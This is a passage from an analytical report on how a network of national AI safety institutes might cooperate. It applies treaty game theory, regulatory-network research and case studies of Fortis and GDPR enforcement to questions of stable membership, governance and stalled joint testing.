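Only a group of four is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. Larger groups shrink because the remaining members would keep acting after one left. An institute that leaves a group of ten gets 9 from the other nine, which is 2.5 more than it got as a signatory. The next to leave also gains 2.5, and this continues until four remain. In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit of one act to each member.

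Every institute would rather be one of the six outsiders, and the model does not determine which four will sign. If the institutes decide one after another, however, the first six refuse and the last four have to sign. An institute therefore benefits from refusing early, provided that the others believe its refusal is final.

When acting costs more, more institutes sign, but they have less to gain from cooperating. If acting costs 1.5, only two institutes sign, and the ten together get 17 of the 85 they could have had. If it costs 9.5, all ten sign, but each gains only 0.5. In one of Barrett's own examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation because acting costs each of them 149 times the benefit it gets from a single act, and each ends up with a net gain of 1. He concluded that agreements of this kind achieve least when there is most to gain. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International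 Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), found that such agreements could do little when many countries shared a resource.

### Why repetition does not raise the number

Repeated dealings may not be enough to keep institutes cooperating. In theory, any number of them could do so, if they are patient enough, under the threat that one defection will end cooperation for good. But Barrett argues that they would not carry out the threat, because they can renegotiate and would all prefer to start again after a defection.

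He therefore looked for a punishment that the others would want to impose. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, the defector makes amends by acting alone for one round, while the others stop acting and get 1 each. If they forgave the defector and all resumed work immediately, each would get N − 3.5, where N is the number of players. This is 0.5 with four players, so they prefer to punish, but 1.5 with five, so they prefer to forgive and a member thinking of defecting has little reason to fear punishment. With these numbers, repetition can sustain full cooperation among four institutes but not among five or more, the same limit as before.

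### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that outsiders get the benefits without joining. If the signatories could share their results only with one another, an outsider would get 0. Once four had signed, the fifth would gain 1.5 by joining, and the others would follow until all ten had joined, each with a net gain of 6.5. Institutes can withhold unpublished results from outsiders, but not a published method. Outsiders also benefit when a developer repairs a flaw that the institutes found, because people everywhere then use the safer model. And a government might think it reckless to hide from an ally that a model helps attackers, in which case the ally would have no reason to join.

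The Montreal Protocol uses a related remedy by restricting trade between its parties and other countries. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riding. Osmani and Tol object that his type of model needs different assumptions to explain treaties with as many members as the Protocol. Their objection applies to the basic version above, in which signatories can put pressure on outsiders only by refusing to act.

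The model also makes all ten institutes identical, although real institutes differ. An institute that gained 4 from each of its own evaluations would run them without any agreement. The model also adds up the benefits of each contribution, so it suits a programme of tests on many different AI models, shared research or the collection of incident reports. The volunteer's dilemma better fits a single test that one institute could run for everyone.

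Barrett's signatories also care about one another's benefits as much as their own when they decide whether to act. A more selfish group can be larger. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) found in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that an agreement can have many members, and gain more over time, if the signatories cooperate only partially. The ten-institute example suggests how this might work if each signatory values a benefit to another signatory at 30% of a benefit to itself. With ten signatories, one act is worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to the institute that performs it, which is more than the 3.5 it costs. With nine, it is worth only 3.4. The others would therefore stop if one institute left, so none wants to leave. But the group is fragile, because if one institute lost its funding, the other nine would stop too.

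### Promises that are easy to keep

Even if every member of the Network keeps its promises, they may have promised very little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument against scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties despite weak enforcement. It compared those scholars to a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because the orchestra makes few mistakes in concert after cutting them by 75%. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

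To judge an agreement, one needs to know its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create stronger temptations to violate them and need heavier punishments. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a violation brings two rounds of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

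Downs and colleagues found that many arms agreements without enforcement were shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. The second allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments became deeper. Later arms treaties, however, cut nuclear and conventional arms substantially with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept these as possible exceptions but doubt that they were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system whose plans would be the baseline had disappeared.

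They called their opponents the "managerial school", because these scholars treat most violations as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. On this view, states usually break a rule because it is ambiguous, they lack the means to follow it or circumstances have changed. They need clearer rules, technical help and openness more than threats. Chayes and Chayes (1993), two of the school's leading members, had already partly answered the charge of shallowness in *On Compliance*. They argued that negotiators "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover" their interests rather than arriving with fixed ones. For the convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol, the State Department had to clear the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, NASA, the environment agency and several other offices. After so much work, officials tend to follow the rule they have agreed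 on, since reconsidering it takes time and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues.

If this is right, it is hard to establish what a state would have done anyway. An institute might learn at a Network meeting that a test is valuable, promise to run it, and then do so for its own reasons. The promise would be shallow compared with what the institute wanted after the meeting, but without the Network it might never have run the test. Downs and colleagues suggest using states' position when they signed, or the trend before that, as a rough baseline. For the institutes, this would mean comparing their later actions with the budgets and test plans they had before making a promise.

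Neither side can settle the matter with compliance rates. Chayes and Chayes themselves deny that anyone can measure states' general tendency to comply, and treat that tendency as a useful working assumption. They ask how one should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also acknowledge that a treaty can fail completely even when every member complies. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

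Both camps cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, states limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. States then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could now see whether a ship complied, as the managerial school would recommend. But port authorities could also detain a ship that did not, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. It is impossible to tell from this case which change mattered more, because they happened together. For the institutes, the case supports making promises that partners can check, such as hiring a set number of staff or delivering a test report by a set date. The institutes have no obvious equivalent to detaining a ship, except perhaps withholding results from a member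 that breaks its promise.

Barrett thought both sides had missed part of the problem, which is that states may well feel bound to keep the agreements they sign, but no norm obliges them to sign. In his model, six of ten states stay outside the agreement even when those that join comply fully. Downs and colleagues also saw a possible conflict between the depth of an agreement and the number of states in it. A small group of states that rarely need to break the rules might set itself stricter ones, and the benefit could outweigh the contributions lost by leaving others out. They did not know whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership.

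## How networks of regulators are organised and where they stall

In Barrett's model, each country is one player with one set of interests. But the officials who meet in the Network come from technical offices, and they may agree more readily with a foreign colleague than with their own finance ministry. In a network of regulators, such agencies deal with one another directly and on a standing basis, usually without a treaty or any power to bind one another. Most institutes are not regulators, but they cooperate in the same way.

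### The case for networks

In 1974, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew attention to direct dealings between agencies of different governments, which they called transgovernmental relations. Slaughter (1997), in *The Real New World Order*, described the state as separating into courts, agencies and legislatures, each building its own ties abroad. Some of these ties filled gaps that treaties had left. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, notes that governments failed to set up a global competition regime in 1947 and never put a world authority in charge of banks or securities markets, so national regulators formed their own networks.

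Slaughter (2004) made the fullest case for networks of regulators in *A New World Order*, crediting them with speed, flexibility and sustained attention to one set of problems. The officials who will carry out a solution also help design it, whereas diplomats agree on a text first and leave their governments to work out how to apply it. Officials can only persuade one another inside the network, but at home each has whatever legal powers the government has granted, so an official who comes back convinced can act.

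This last advantage is smaller for AI institutes. When foreign colleagues persuade a banking supervisor, she can change what banks must do, whereas a British AI tester can only change her own tests and advise ministers. Only the EU AI Office could use what it learns to make demands of a developer directly.

But Slaughter also argues that information can change behaviour without a command. She takes this idea from the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who called it regulation by information. It depends on people believing the source. An agency in a network has a reputation to protect among colleagues who understand its work, and outsiders who know this have more reason to trust it. If several institutes publish the same finding about a model's safeguards, the developer will find it harder to dismiss than if only one had.

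Slaughter draws much of her evidence from Kal Raustiala's study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. Raustiala found that networks carry rules and practices from stronger agencies to weaker ones, and help the weaker ones meet their international obligations. The American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, signed cooperation agreements with foreign agencies and trained hundreds of their staff each year in its methods. If a partner lacked the legal powers to cooperate fully, the SEC generally asked it to seek new legislation. Raustiala also pointed to network effects, in which a common approach becomes more useful to each member as others adopt it.

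He expected the most convergence where one regulator dominates, as the SEC did in securities regulation. In antitrust, where American and European authorities both had influence, countries clustered around different models. AI testing looks more like antitrust, because Britain has the larger institute and the United States has most of the leading developers. If their methods diverged, the other members could split between them.

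Slaughter acknowledges that she cannot support her claims systematically and is generalising from clusters of examples. Many of these examples involve agencies that wanted the same thing. For example, foreign governments sent American regulators many requests for training, and the Americans were glad to provide it because capable partners made their own work easier. She is more cautious about unwilling members. A bad reputation embarrasses an agency but does not penalise it, although she suggests that a network could deny such a member information or committee seats.

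### Agencies answer to their own governments

Verdier's article replied directly to Slaughter. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, he argues that regulators cannot pursue the best global policy for its own sake, because legislatures, courts and ministers hold them to account for serving people at home. When two standards would favour different countries, regulators divide much as diplomats would.

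Diplomats, though, have more to bargain with. In the earlier game with two candidate standards, A's standard was worth 3 to institute A and 2 to institute B. If A's government gave B's a concession worth half a unit, for example on trade, each side would have 2.5 and little reason to keep arguing. An AI institute has no authority to offer a trade concession. Verdier expects networks to settle such disputes by weakening the standard until no member objects, or by adopting whatever the powerful members want.

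He then argues that a regulator under pressure from a domestic industry may quietly relax even an agreed standard, and that the network can neither monitor nor punish this. His case studies are consistent with this argument. Regulators in developed markets cooperated well against securities fraud, and competition authorities reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. But banks gradually won looser national versions of the common capital rules, and the committee that wrote the rules could do little about it. Verdier (2013) added that banks had long had detailed standards, while progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies had been negligible.

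*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), published on the same blog, answers him and defends networks. The respondent asks whether networks fail more often than treaties, arguing that large treaty bodies such as the United Nations and the International Court of Justice are often inactive because they have signed up so many countries. The respondent also objects to treating coordination as a minor achievement. People sign contracts because both sides expect to gain, and nobody calls a contract a failure for that reason. Specialists may also notice chances for mutual gain that diplomats would miss.

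This is a good reply for the AI institutes, because there is no alternative treaty on testing frontier models. Choosing a shared format for test results is also the kind of problem that Verdier agrees networks can solve. The institutes can also make some trades of their own. If they have to settle both a reporting format and a scale for grading capabilities, each side can have its way on one.

The reply is less convincing for burdensome or contentious tasks. The respondent conceded that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work", and cited the financial crisis then under way. The banking and securities networks had hardly responded, and political leaders in the G20 had taken over. An AI safety institute would face a similar test if it found a dangerous flaw in a model from an ally's most valuable company.

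Neither side explains why some networks do much better than others. Zaring (2009), in *What Makes Networks Effective*, called this a gap in the theory and noted that scholars do not agree on what counts as success. He proposed comparing networks that the SEC had joined, because focusing on one agency holds some other differences constant. Networks can differ, for example, in who runs them.

### Who runs the network

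*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) distinguishes three ways of running a network of independent organisations. Under shared governance, the members make all decisions together and none has a special role. Under the second arrangement, one member acts as lead organisation and coordinates the main activities and decisions, sometimes at its own expense. Under the third, a separate administrative body, which may be one person or a whole office, is set up only to run the network.

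They argue that no form is best in general, and that four conditions determine which is likely to work.

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for common skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Thin, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

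Shared governance needs widespread trust because there is no central body and members have to rely on what the others tell them. A network run by a lead organisation needs less, since each member has to trust only the leader. If a separate body runs the network, members have to supervise that body together, which takes some trust and a fair amount of agreement about its purpose. The network as a whole also needs skills such as raising money, checking quality and settling disputes, and it needs more of them when its members' tasks depend more on one another.

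Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. They borrow this range from research on small groups and do not treat it as a firm limit. Their whole scheme is a set of propositions rather than tested results. Many of their examples are health services, welfare agencies and businesses, whose staff can usually meet without long-distance travel.

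With ten members on five continents, the Network is already too large for shared governance by this standard. Trust is probably uneven, because some members had bilateral agreements before the Network existed and others had none. Members agree that better measurement is valuable, but they differ on how much to restrict developers, and several prefer not to use the word "safety". These conditions favour a lead organisation, and Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025. Joint testing, however, favours a separate body, because institutes testing the same model need common software, secure ways to exchange results and someone to check that everyone followed the method.

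A lead organisation also eases the second-order problem, since one member takes on the work of organising the rest. But the network may come to serve the leader's goals, and the other members may lose interest. Provan and Kenis warn that a leader may lack the skills the members need and may be unwilling to pay to acquire them. If Britain's institute is strong in cybersecurity and the other members most want help with testing in their own languages, the institute has little reason to hire linguists for them.

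Shared governance has the opposite weakness. Members start out enthusiastic, tire of the meetings, and leave a few colleagues to do most of the work. Those few grow frustrated and gradually take control, so a network can end up with a leader it never chose. A separate body spreads decisions more evenly, but members may come to see it as a bureaucracy. It also needs a budget, so members again have to agree on who pays.

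A network with a suitable form may still fail to act. Suppose the institutes agree in January to test a new model together by June, but no result has appeared by September. At least four processes could have caused this, and each would leave different evidence.

### Waiting for everyone to agree

The members may have stalled because one of them would not accept the plan. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, studied this problem in German federalism and the European Community, where member governments took part directly in central decisions that in effect required unanimity. He argued that this combination systematically produces worse policies than the members could have had, unless they try to solve a shared problem rather than win a bargain. In both cases they mostly bargained, and he described the result for Europe as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without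 progress".

Requiring unanimity can block proposals that most members support. If each of ten institutes is 90% likely to accept a proposal, and they decide independently, all ten accept it only 35% of the time. If seven votes were enough, the proposal would pass 99% of the time. Members who expect a veto also weaken their proposals in advance, so the decisions that do pass unanimously may have little substance.

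A unanimity rule is hard to escape because the members would need unanimity to abolish it. Each member may want to keep its own veto even if it dislikes the others', especially if it is small and has no other influence. Doing nothing also leaves existing arrangements in place, so a member that benefits from them can ask for concessions in return for letting the others proceed.

The joint-decision trap applies to only some of the institutes' tasks. The institutes cannot bind one another, so a statement or standard in the name of all ten in effect needs everyone's consent. But six institutes can test a model together without the other four's consent. *Fritz W. Scharpf, "The Joint-Decision Trap"*, a later chapter on the theory, likewise finds that it explains important parts of European decision-making but by no means all of it.

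If a veto delayed the joint test, there should be a draft plan and an identifiable objection to it. Later drafts would probably be vaguer. The clearest sign of a veto would be that work began soon after the members allowed a smaller group to do it. If work did not begin soon after that, the members were probably waiting for something other than agreement.

### Waiting for someone to take charge

In other cases, all ten institutes welcome the joint test, but each assumes that another will write the software or approach the developer, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. Provan and Kenis observe that as shared-governance networks grow, members either ignore critical common business or spend a lot of time trying to coordinate it. Members also have little formal accountability for the network's goals, because their own boards or ministers judge them on other things.

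Even for a single country, it can be unclear who is responsible for a task. France belongs to the Network both directly and through the European Union, so French officials and the EU AI Office could each assume the other was handling it. Within a government, a technical institute might leave a task to the foreign ministry, which might consider it too technical.

Shared tasks keep going undone because no single institute is blamed. Partners can complain to a named institute that misses a deadline, but when a task belongs to all ten members, none of them is embarrassed by the failure. Volunteering can also lead to more work, because colleagues tend to ask the same willing office again. An institute with twenty staff may learn to stay silent when the chair asks for volunteers.

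An observer would find statements of support for the joint test but no author, budget line or first draft. There might also be two half-finished versions of the same tool. The remedy is for the coordinator to name one institute and a date, which takes so little effort that it can also serve as a test of what caused the delay. If the work then gets done, the obstacle was unclear responsibility. If the institute starts explaining why the plan is unacceptable, the obstacle was a disagreement that already existed.

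### Keeping results back

Institutes that have run the test by June may still be unable to share their results with the others. A developer may have granted access on condition that its trade secrets stay with one institute. National law may forbid an institute to pass on certain data, and security services may classify a result that would help someone build a weapon. Competition between companies can also discourage sharing, because a government that wants its own developers to do well has a reason not to publicise their faults. Provan and Kenis note that organisations with similar purposes may struggle to cooperate when competition makes them reluctant to share information.

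Wider sharing also increases the risk of a leak. If each of nine recipients has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is about 17%. An institute could reasonably share a document with one trusted partner but refuse to share it with all nine. The institute that discloses the document bears most of the damage from a leak, while the benefits go to the recipients.

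Secrecy is hard to correct because institutes can't see what they are missing. Partners cannot offer a fair exchange for a finding they don't know exists. An institute that receives only summaries is likely to send only summaries in return, and after a while everyone may regard this as normal. Slaughter's idea of punishing unreliable members by denying them information could make the habit worse.

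Publication can be a political decision even where a network exists to inform people. Slaughter describes the environmental commission that Canada, Mexico and the United States created alongside their 1990s trade agreement. Private groups could complain that one of the three governments was failing to enforce its own environmental laws. The commission's staff could then ask to investigate, but the three environment ministers, including the accused government's, had to vote before the staff compiled a record of the facts and again before the public could see it.

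When secrecy blocks coordination, institutes complete work but do not share the results across the network. One would expect test reports to stay inside individual institutes or be shared in pairs under legal agreements, with long waits for lawyers or security officials. Routine material such as software and reporting formats would still circulate. If the results are shared quickly once partners have security clearances or the developer's contract has a new clause, secrecy was the cause.

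Withholding test results is a coordination failure only if the members could have found a safe way to share them. If a developer would end all testing rather than let ten governments see the results, giving them to one institute may be the best arrangement the Network can get.

### A change of government

A national body may also stop supporting a joint test within months of agreeing to it, for example if a new minister moves its engineers to other work or a new government decides that it should promote the domestic industry. Judging by Verdier's argument, such reversals are a normal hazard for networks, because an agency's position depends on the politicians who oversee it, and they change.

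A member can halt a network without leaving it. Gray (2018) recounts the history of the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, in *Life, Death, or Zombie*. An uprising in Algeria interrupted the union's work four months after its founding. Meetings continued for some years but stopped in 1994, after Libya declined its turn in the presidency. Algeria held a summit in 2001 to revive the union, but the summit collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. The members did not all meet again until 2012.

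Political changes can always be reversed, which encourages everyone to wait. The other members may hold a place open for a powerful partner rather than offend it by reorganising. Officials who expect a new director in a few months have little reason to begin a two-year project. Waiting can be sensible for each of them, but it may delay their joint work by years.

A formal departure may do less damage than this sort of uncertainty. Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but the exit of a regional hegemon can lead to reform or make the organisation more resilient. One plausible reason is that the remaining members then know what their situation is.

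Timing is the best clue that a member is contributing less because of domestic change. Its contributions would fall soon after an election, a dismissal or a budget cut. They would fall across all its partnerships, including those that involve no secrets, and its work at home might shrink too. The American center lost two directors and stopped publishing research in 2026, which fits domestic change better than a dispute within the Network. If a government now prefers less cooperation, any remaining coordination failure is among the other nine members.

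### Zombie organisations

An organisation can be inactive for years without ending. To measure how common this is, Gray started with 171 international organisations that had more than two members, regular meetings and a secretariat, and kept those that aimed at least for free trade among their members. This left 70 organisations between 1948 and 2013, counting successive versions of the same body separately. They lasted nineteen years on average.

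For each year, Gray checked whether an organisation was active and whether its members traded as much as a gravity model predicted. The model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language or border. She classed an organisation as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if it kept up some activity but its members traded less. She counted it as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive, whatever its members' trade.

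About 52% of the sample was alive, 38% zombie and 10% dead. An organisation can move between these categories from year to year, so the figures do not mean that 38% of the organisations became zombies permanently. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. This does not conflict with the figures above, because that study covers many kinds of organisation over two centuries and counts how many eventually disappeared.

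Gray thought that good staff with freedom to act would keep an organisation alive. She could not measure staff quality directly, so she used the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees for living in the secretariat's city. This was zero for Brussels, 25% for Jakarta and 50% for Freetown. For freedom to act, she used an existing scale that runs from no independent institutions to institutions that make the main decisions. Organisations in cities with higher hardship pay were more likely to be zombies or dead than alive, and those with more autonomous staff were less so. The autonomy result is less secure because it lost statistical significance when she compared zombies with all other organisations together.

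Trade is a rough measure of what an organisation achieves. If rich neighbours trade heavily, their organisation may count as alive even though its secretariat does nothing. An organisation may also do useful work outside trade, as the Economic Community of West African States did when it became an important peacekeeper despite achieving little in trade. Gray tried to control for such changes of mission, and her scores agree well with other researchers' ratings, so the broad pattern is more credible than the coding of any single case.

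Her percentages do not apply to a body like the Network, because she studied only organisations with a permanent office, staff and budget, and wrote that others would need different criteria. Informal bodies have since become much more common. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count a rise from 27 to over 140 informal intergovernmental organisations since 1990, while formal ones grew only from 320 to 340. The informal ones have no secretariat, so they have no secretariat city to attract or repel good staff. The Network's nearest equivalent to a secretariat is the coordinating team inside the lead institute.

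An informal network costs little to run, which should help it survive as a zombie. But it has no permanent employees whose jobs depend on it, so it could also fade away without anyone deciding to close it. Gray's data cannot show which tendency is stronger.

Her distinction between activity and output is easier to apply to the institutes. Activity would mean meetings and workshops, and output would mean completed joint tests or common methods that members actually use. However, there is no gravity model for AI testing, so an observer would have to estimate how much the institutes would have done separately. Downs and colleagues had the same difficulty in judging the depth of treaties.

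Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, judges idle periods less harshly. She now compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, and distinguishes life, stagnation, change and decline. Continued meetings can preserve contacts and knowledge until politics becomes more favourable. She also separates organisations that lack the capacity to deliver from those whose members no longer want much from them. More staff would help only the first kind.

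The Network's change of name in December 2025 could be a sign of either stagnation or real change. Gray's earlier study found that zombies often rename themselves to try to revive themselves, as Central Asian governments did with their economic organisation five times in twenty years. But the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation also changed its name when it became the OECD, and Gray treats that as a real transformation.

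## Regulatory networks that failed to act together

The three networks described here failed to act together even though their members met regularly, had legal powers and knew one another's staff. European governments could not keep the banking group Fortis together in 2008, EU data protection authorities took years to decide cases against the largest technology companies, and aviation authorities around the world accepted an American assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX that had missed a dangerous flaw.

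### Fortis

Fortis was a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group with a large subsidiary in Luxembourg. Its collapse could have damaged the financial system in all three countries. Belgium's banking commission, the CBFA, coordinated supervision of the group because its main bank was Belgian, while the Dutch central bank, DNB, supervised much of the Dutch business.

The three countries had promised to work together if such a bank got into trouble. The European Union's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation between the Financial Supervisory Authorities, Central Banks* (2008), dated 1 June, updated a 2005 agreement. It came with practical guidelines and a template for assessing how far a crisis might spread, but contained much less about who would pay. The de Larosière Group, a panel that the European Commission appointed during the crisis, found only two principles in it for sharing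 costs, and neither determines how much each country should pay. The first is that costs should reflect the economic damage each country faced, and the second is that they should reflect how supervisory powers were divided between home and host countries.

The supervisors had plenty of warning. In 2007 Fortis joined Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, then struggled to pay its share. A committee of inquiry of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, later concluded that the Dutch finance minister and DNB could and should have decided differently when they authorised the purchase. According to the committee's timeline, the CBFA formally pressed for clarity about Fortis's exposure to toxic investments on 27 January 2008, yet two days later DNB cleared the sale of ABN AMRO's asset management business to Fortis. From June, DNB raised its own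 concerns with Fortis and the CBFA, but this produced no useful result before the crisis.

The de Larosière Group found that many European supervisors would not discuss the weaknesses of their banks frankly or early enough. But the Fortis case looks more like honest disagreement than secrecy. According to a Basel Committee on Banking Supervision account published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Dutch and Belgian supervisors had shared information for years, but they interpreted it differently and disagreed about how urgent the problem was.

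In the last week of September 2008, large clients withdrew their deposits from Fortis and other banks stopped making it overnight loans. On 29 September the three governments announced an €11.2 billion rescue. Belgium was to contribute €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion, each for 49% of the Fortis businesses in its own country. Even this joint plan therefore divided the group by country, though not completely. *Belgium* (2024), a Yale case study, notes that the Belgian subsidiary also held the group's main Dutch and Luxembourg banking operations.

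The plan lasted less than a week. Depositors kept leaving, and the Dutch authorities could not find a private buyer for the Dutch assets, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*. On 3 October the Dutch government announced it would buy all the Dutch parts, including the share of ABN AMRO, for €16.8 billion. Berendsen (2009) adds that the Dutch government never paid the €4 billion it had promised, and that the Belgian and Dutch governments decided on the break-up without Fortis's board. Belgium then took almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. In December a Brussels court suspended that sale until shareholders had voted, and the parties completed it only in May 2009.

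### Was the break-up a coordination failure?

The three governments announced a joint rescue on 29 September, so they clearly preferred one at that point. By 3 October that rescue had failed to stop the run, so the plan the Dutch abandoned was not working. This was a coordination failure only if a better joint plan was within reach.

There was certainly enough money for a larger joint rescue. The Netherlands alone spent €16.8 billion, one and a half times what all three governments had offered together a few days before. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the Dutch money also bought the ABN AMRO business, which the joint plan left out. The spending was not simply a loss, since the Dutch state received banks and insurers in return. A larger joint sum a week earlier might have calmed depositors, though nobody can establish that it would have.

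Dividing the cost was harder. Suppose a rescue costs 10 and spares Belgium and the Netherlands a loss of 6 each and Luxembourg a loss of 3. No country would pay for it alone, but together they would avoid losses of 15. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could pay 4, 4 and 2, or 5.5, 3.5 and 1, and every country would still gain. Each government therefore has a reason to understate how much it would lose without the rescue, and they have to agree on a split over a weekend while depositors are withdrawing their money. The Basel Committee observed that without an existing rule for sharing losses, national authorities usually try to minimise the losses of their own taxpayers, depositors and creditors, to whom they are accountable.

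Another bank rescue that autumn suggests that this kind of loyalty does not always break up a group. Dexia was a Belgian and French bank with a large presence in Luxembourg. Public and private investors put in €6.4 billion, and on 9 October Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee its borrowing jointly. Belgium covered 60.5% of the guarantee, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. These shares broadly followed the stakes that each country's public bodies and institutional investors held in the bank, so the governments already had a formula for dividing the guarantee. Luxembourg's 22% share of the first Fortis plan had no comparable basis.

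Belgian and Luxembourg ministers answered to the same voters in the Fortis and Dexia cases, so national loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. Fortis was probably also easier to split because it had not finished absorbing ABN AMRO. The Dexia arrangement delayed the problem more than it solved it, since three years later Belgium nationalised Dexia's Belgian bank and the group broke up.

Weak laws made matters worse. According to the Basel Committee, neither Dutch nor Belgian law allowed supervisors to override shareholders quickly to save the financial system. Some formal powers were dangerous to use because announcing them could frighten depositors or allow trading partners to cancel contracts. Better laws would have given the governments options besides buying shares, but would not have settled how to split the cost.

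### From committees to one supervisor

Before the crisis, a policy brief from the think tank Bruegel, reissued in 2025, warned that banks were spreading across Europe while supervision stayed national, and that diverging national views could hamper a response. National supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets met in EU committees, but these only advised the Commission, had few staff and could not make binding decisions. During the crisis, they failed to agree even on common measures for short-selling (betting that a share price will fall).

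In February 2009 the de Larosière Group proposed turning the committees into authorities that could settle disputes between supervisors, and adding a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The Council of the EU took up both ideas that year. The group also wanted governments to agree on criteria for burden sharing before the next crisis. It listed deposits, assets, revenue, payment flows and responsibility for supervision as possible criteria, but did not choose between them. This left the main conflict unresolved, because a country with many depositors but few assets would favour a split by assets.

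The group also considered having the European Central Bank supervise individual banks but rejected the idea. It feared that supervision would interfere with monetary policy and expose the central bank to pressure from finance ministries, because a rescue would need their money. The central bank also had no authority over insurers and did not set monetary policy for every EU country.

Three years later, euro-area leaders chose almost exactly what the group had rejected. By then several governments could barely afford to rescue their banks and wanted money from the common rescue fund. The governments that would pay most into the fund wanted a common supervisor first. The European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest euro-area banks in November 2014, and a common authority for winding up failed banks followed.

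National supervisors could not have made this bargain themselves. As Verdier argues, agencies have little to trade, while finance ministers and heads of government could exchange control over banks for help with their debts. It also took a second crisis to bring about the reform, which settled who supervises the largest banks in the euro area but did not require countries outside the euro to join.

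### Waiting for the lead authority

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, avoids one of the problems in the Fortis case by naming the responsible authority in advance. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country of its main European base. This lead authority investigates complaints from every member state and drafts the decision. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on much of the technology industry.

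This solves the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone knows which authority must act. It also means that if the Irish office is slow, a German authority with spare investigators generally cannot finish the case for it. In an emergency, other authorities can impose temporary measures in their own countries for up to three months, though few have been willing to do so. Norway did in 2023, to stop Meta from targeting advertising based on people's behaviour, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, then had the ban extended across Europe.

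Critics have mostly blamed Ireland for the delays. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Irish officials replied that counting only final decisions overlooks complaints settled amicably, and that decisions against very rich companies have to hold up in court. Both sides could be right, since an office can close thousands of small complaints while cases that affect hundreds of millions of people remain open.

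When the lead authority circulates its draft, the other authorities have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the Board decides, normally within one or two months, by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds. Between 2020 and 2023 the Board issued nine such binding decisions, eight of them on Irish drafts. That is a small number for a system covering the whole EU, but the decisions involved some of the largest companies.

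In the WhatsApp case, for example, most of the time passed before the other authorities had a draft to object to. Ireland opened its inquiry in December 2018 and circulated a draft 24 months later. Other authorities objected, the Board ruled in July 2021, and Ireland announced the final decision that September. The dispute took about nine of the 33 months, and the Board's formal part of it was much shorter. The dispute raised the fine from the €30–50 million Ireland had proposed to €225 million.

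A larger Irish staff might have produced the draft sooner, but the other authorities would still have wanted tougher enforcement than Ireland did. One explanation is that Ireland values the companies' jobs and taxes and was content to treat them leniently, in which case a conflict of interest caused part of the delay. Ireland's enforcement record is ambiguous. It has imposed many of the largest fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, but its draft decision in that case contained no fine, and the Board required one.

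Lawyers offer a procedural explanation. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* attributes slow cases mainly to differences in national procedure, long timelines and limited transparency. Authorities disagreed about what form a complaint had to take and when they could reject it. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* likewise finds that such differences hindered the lead-authority system. This explanation is somewhat persuasive because it applies to every country, including those that nobody suspects of protecting local companies, but it accounts for long cases better than for a fivefold difference in a fine.

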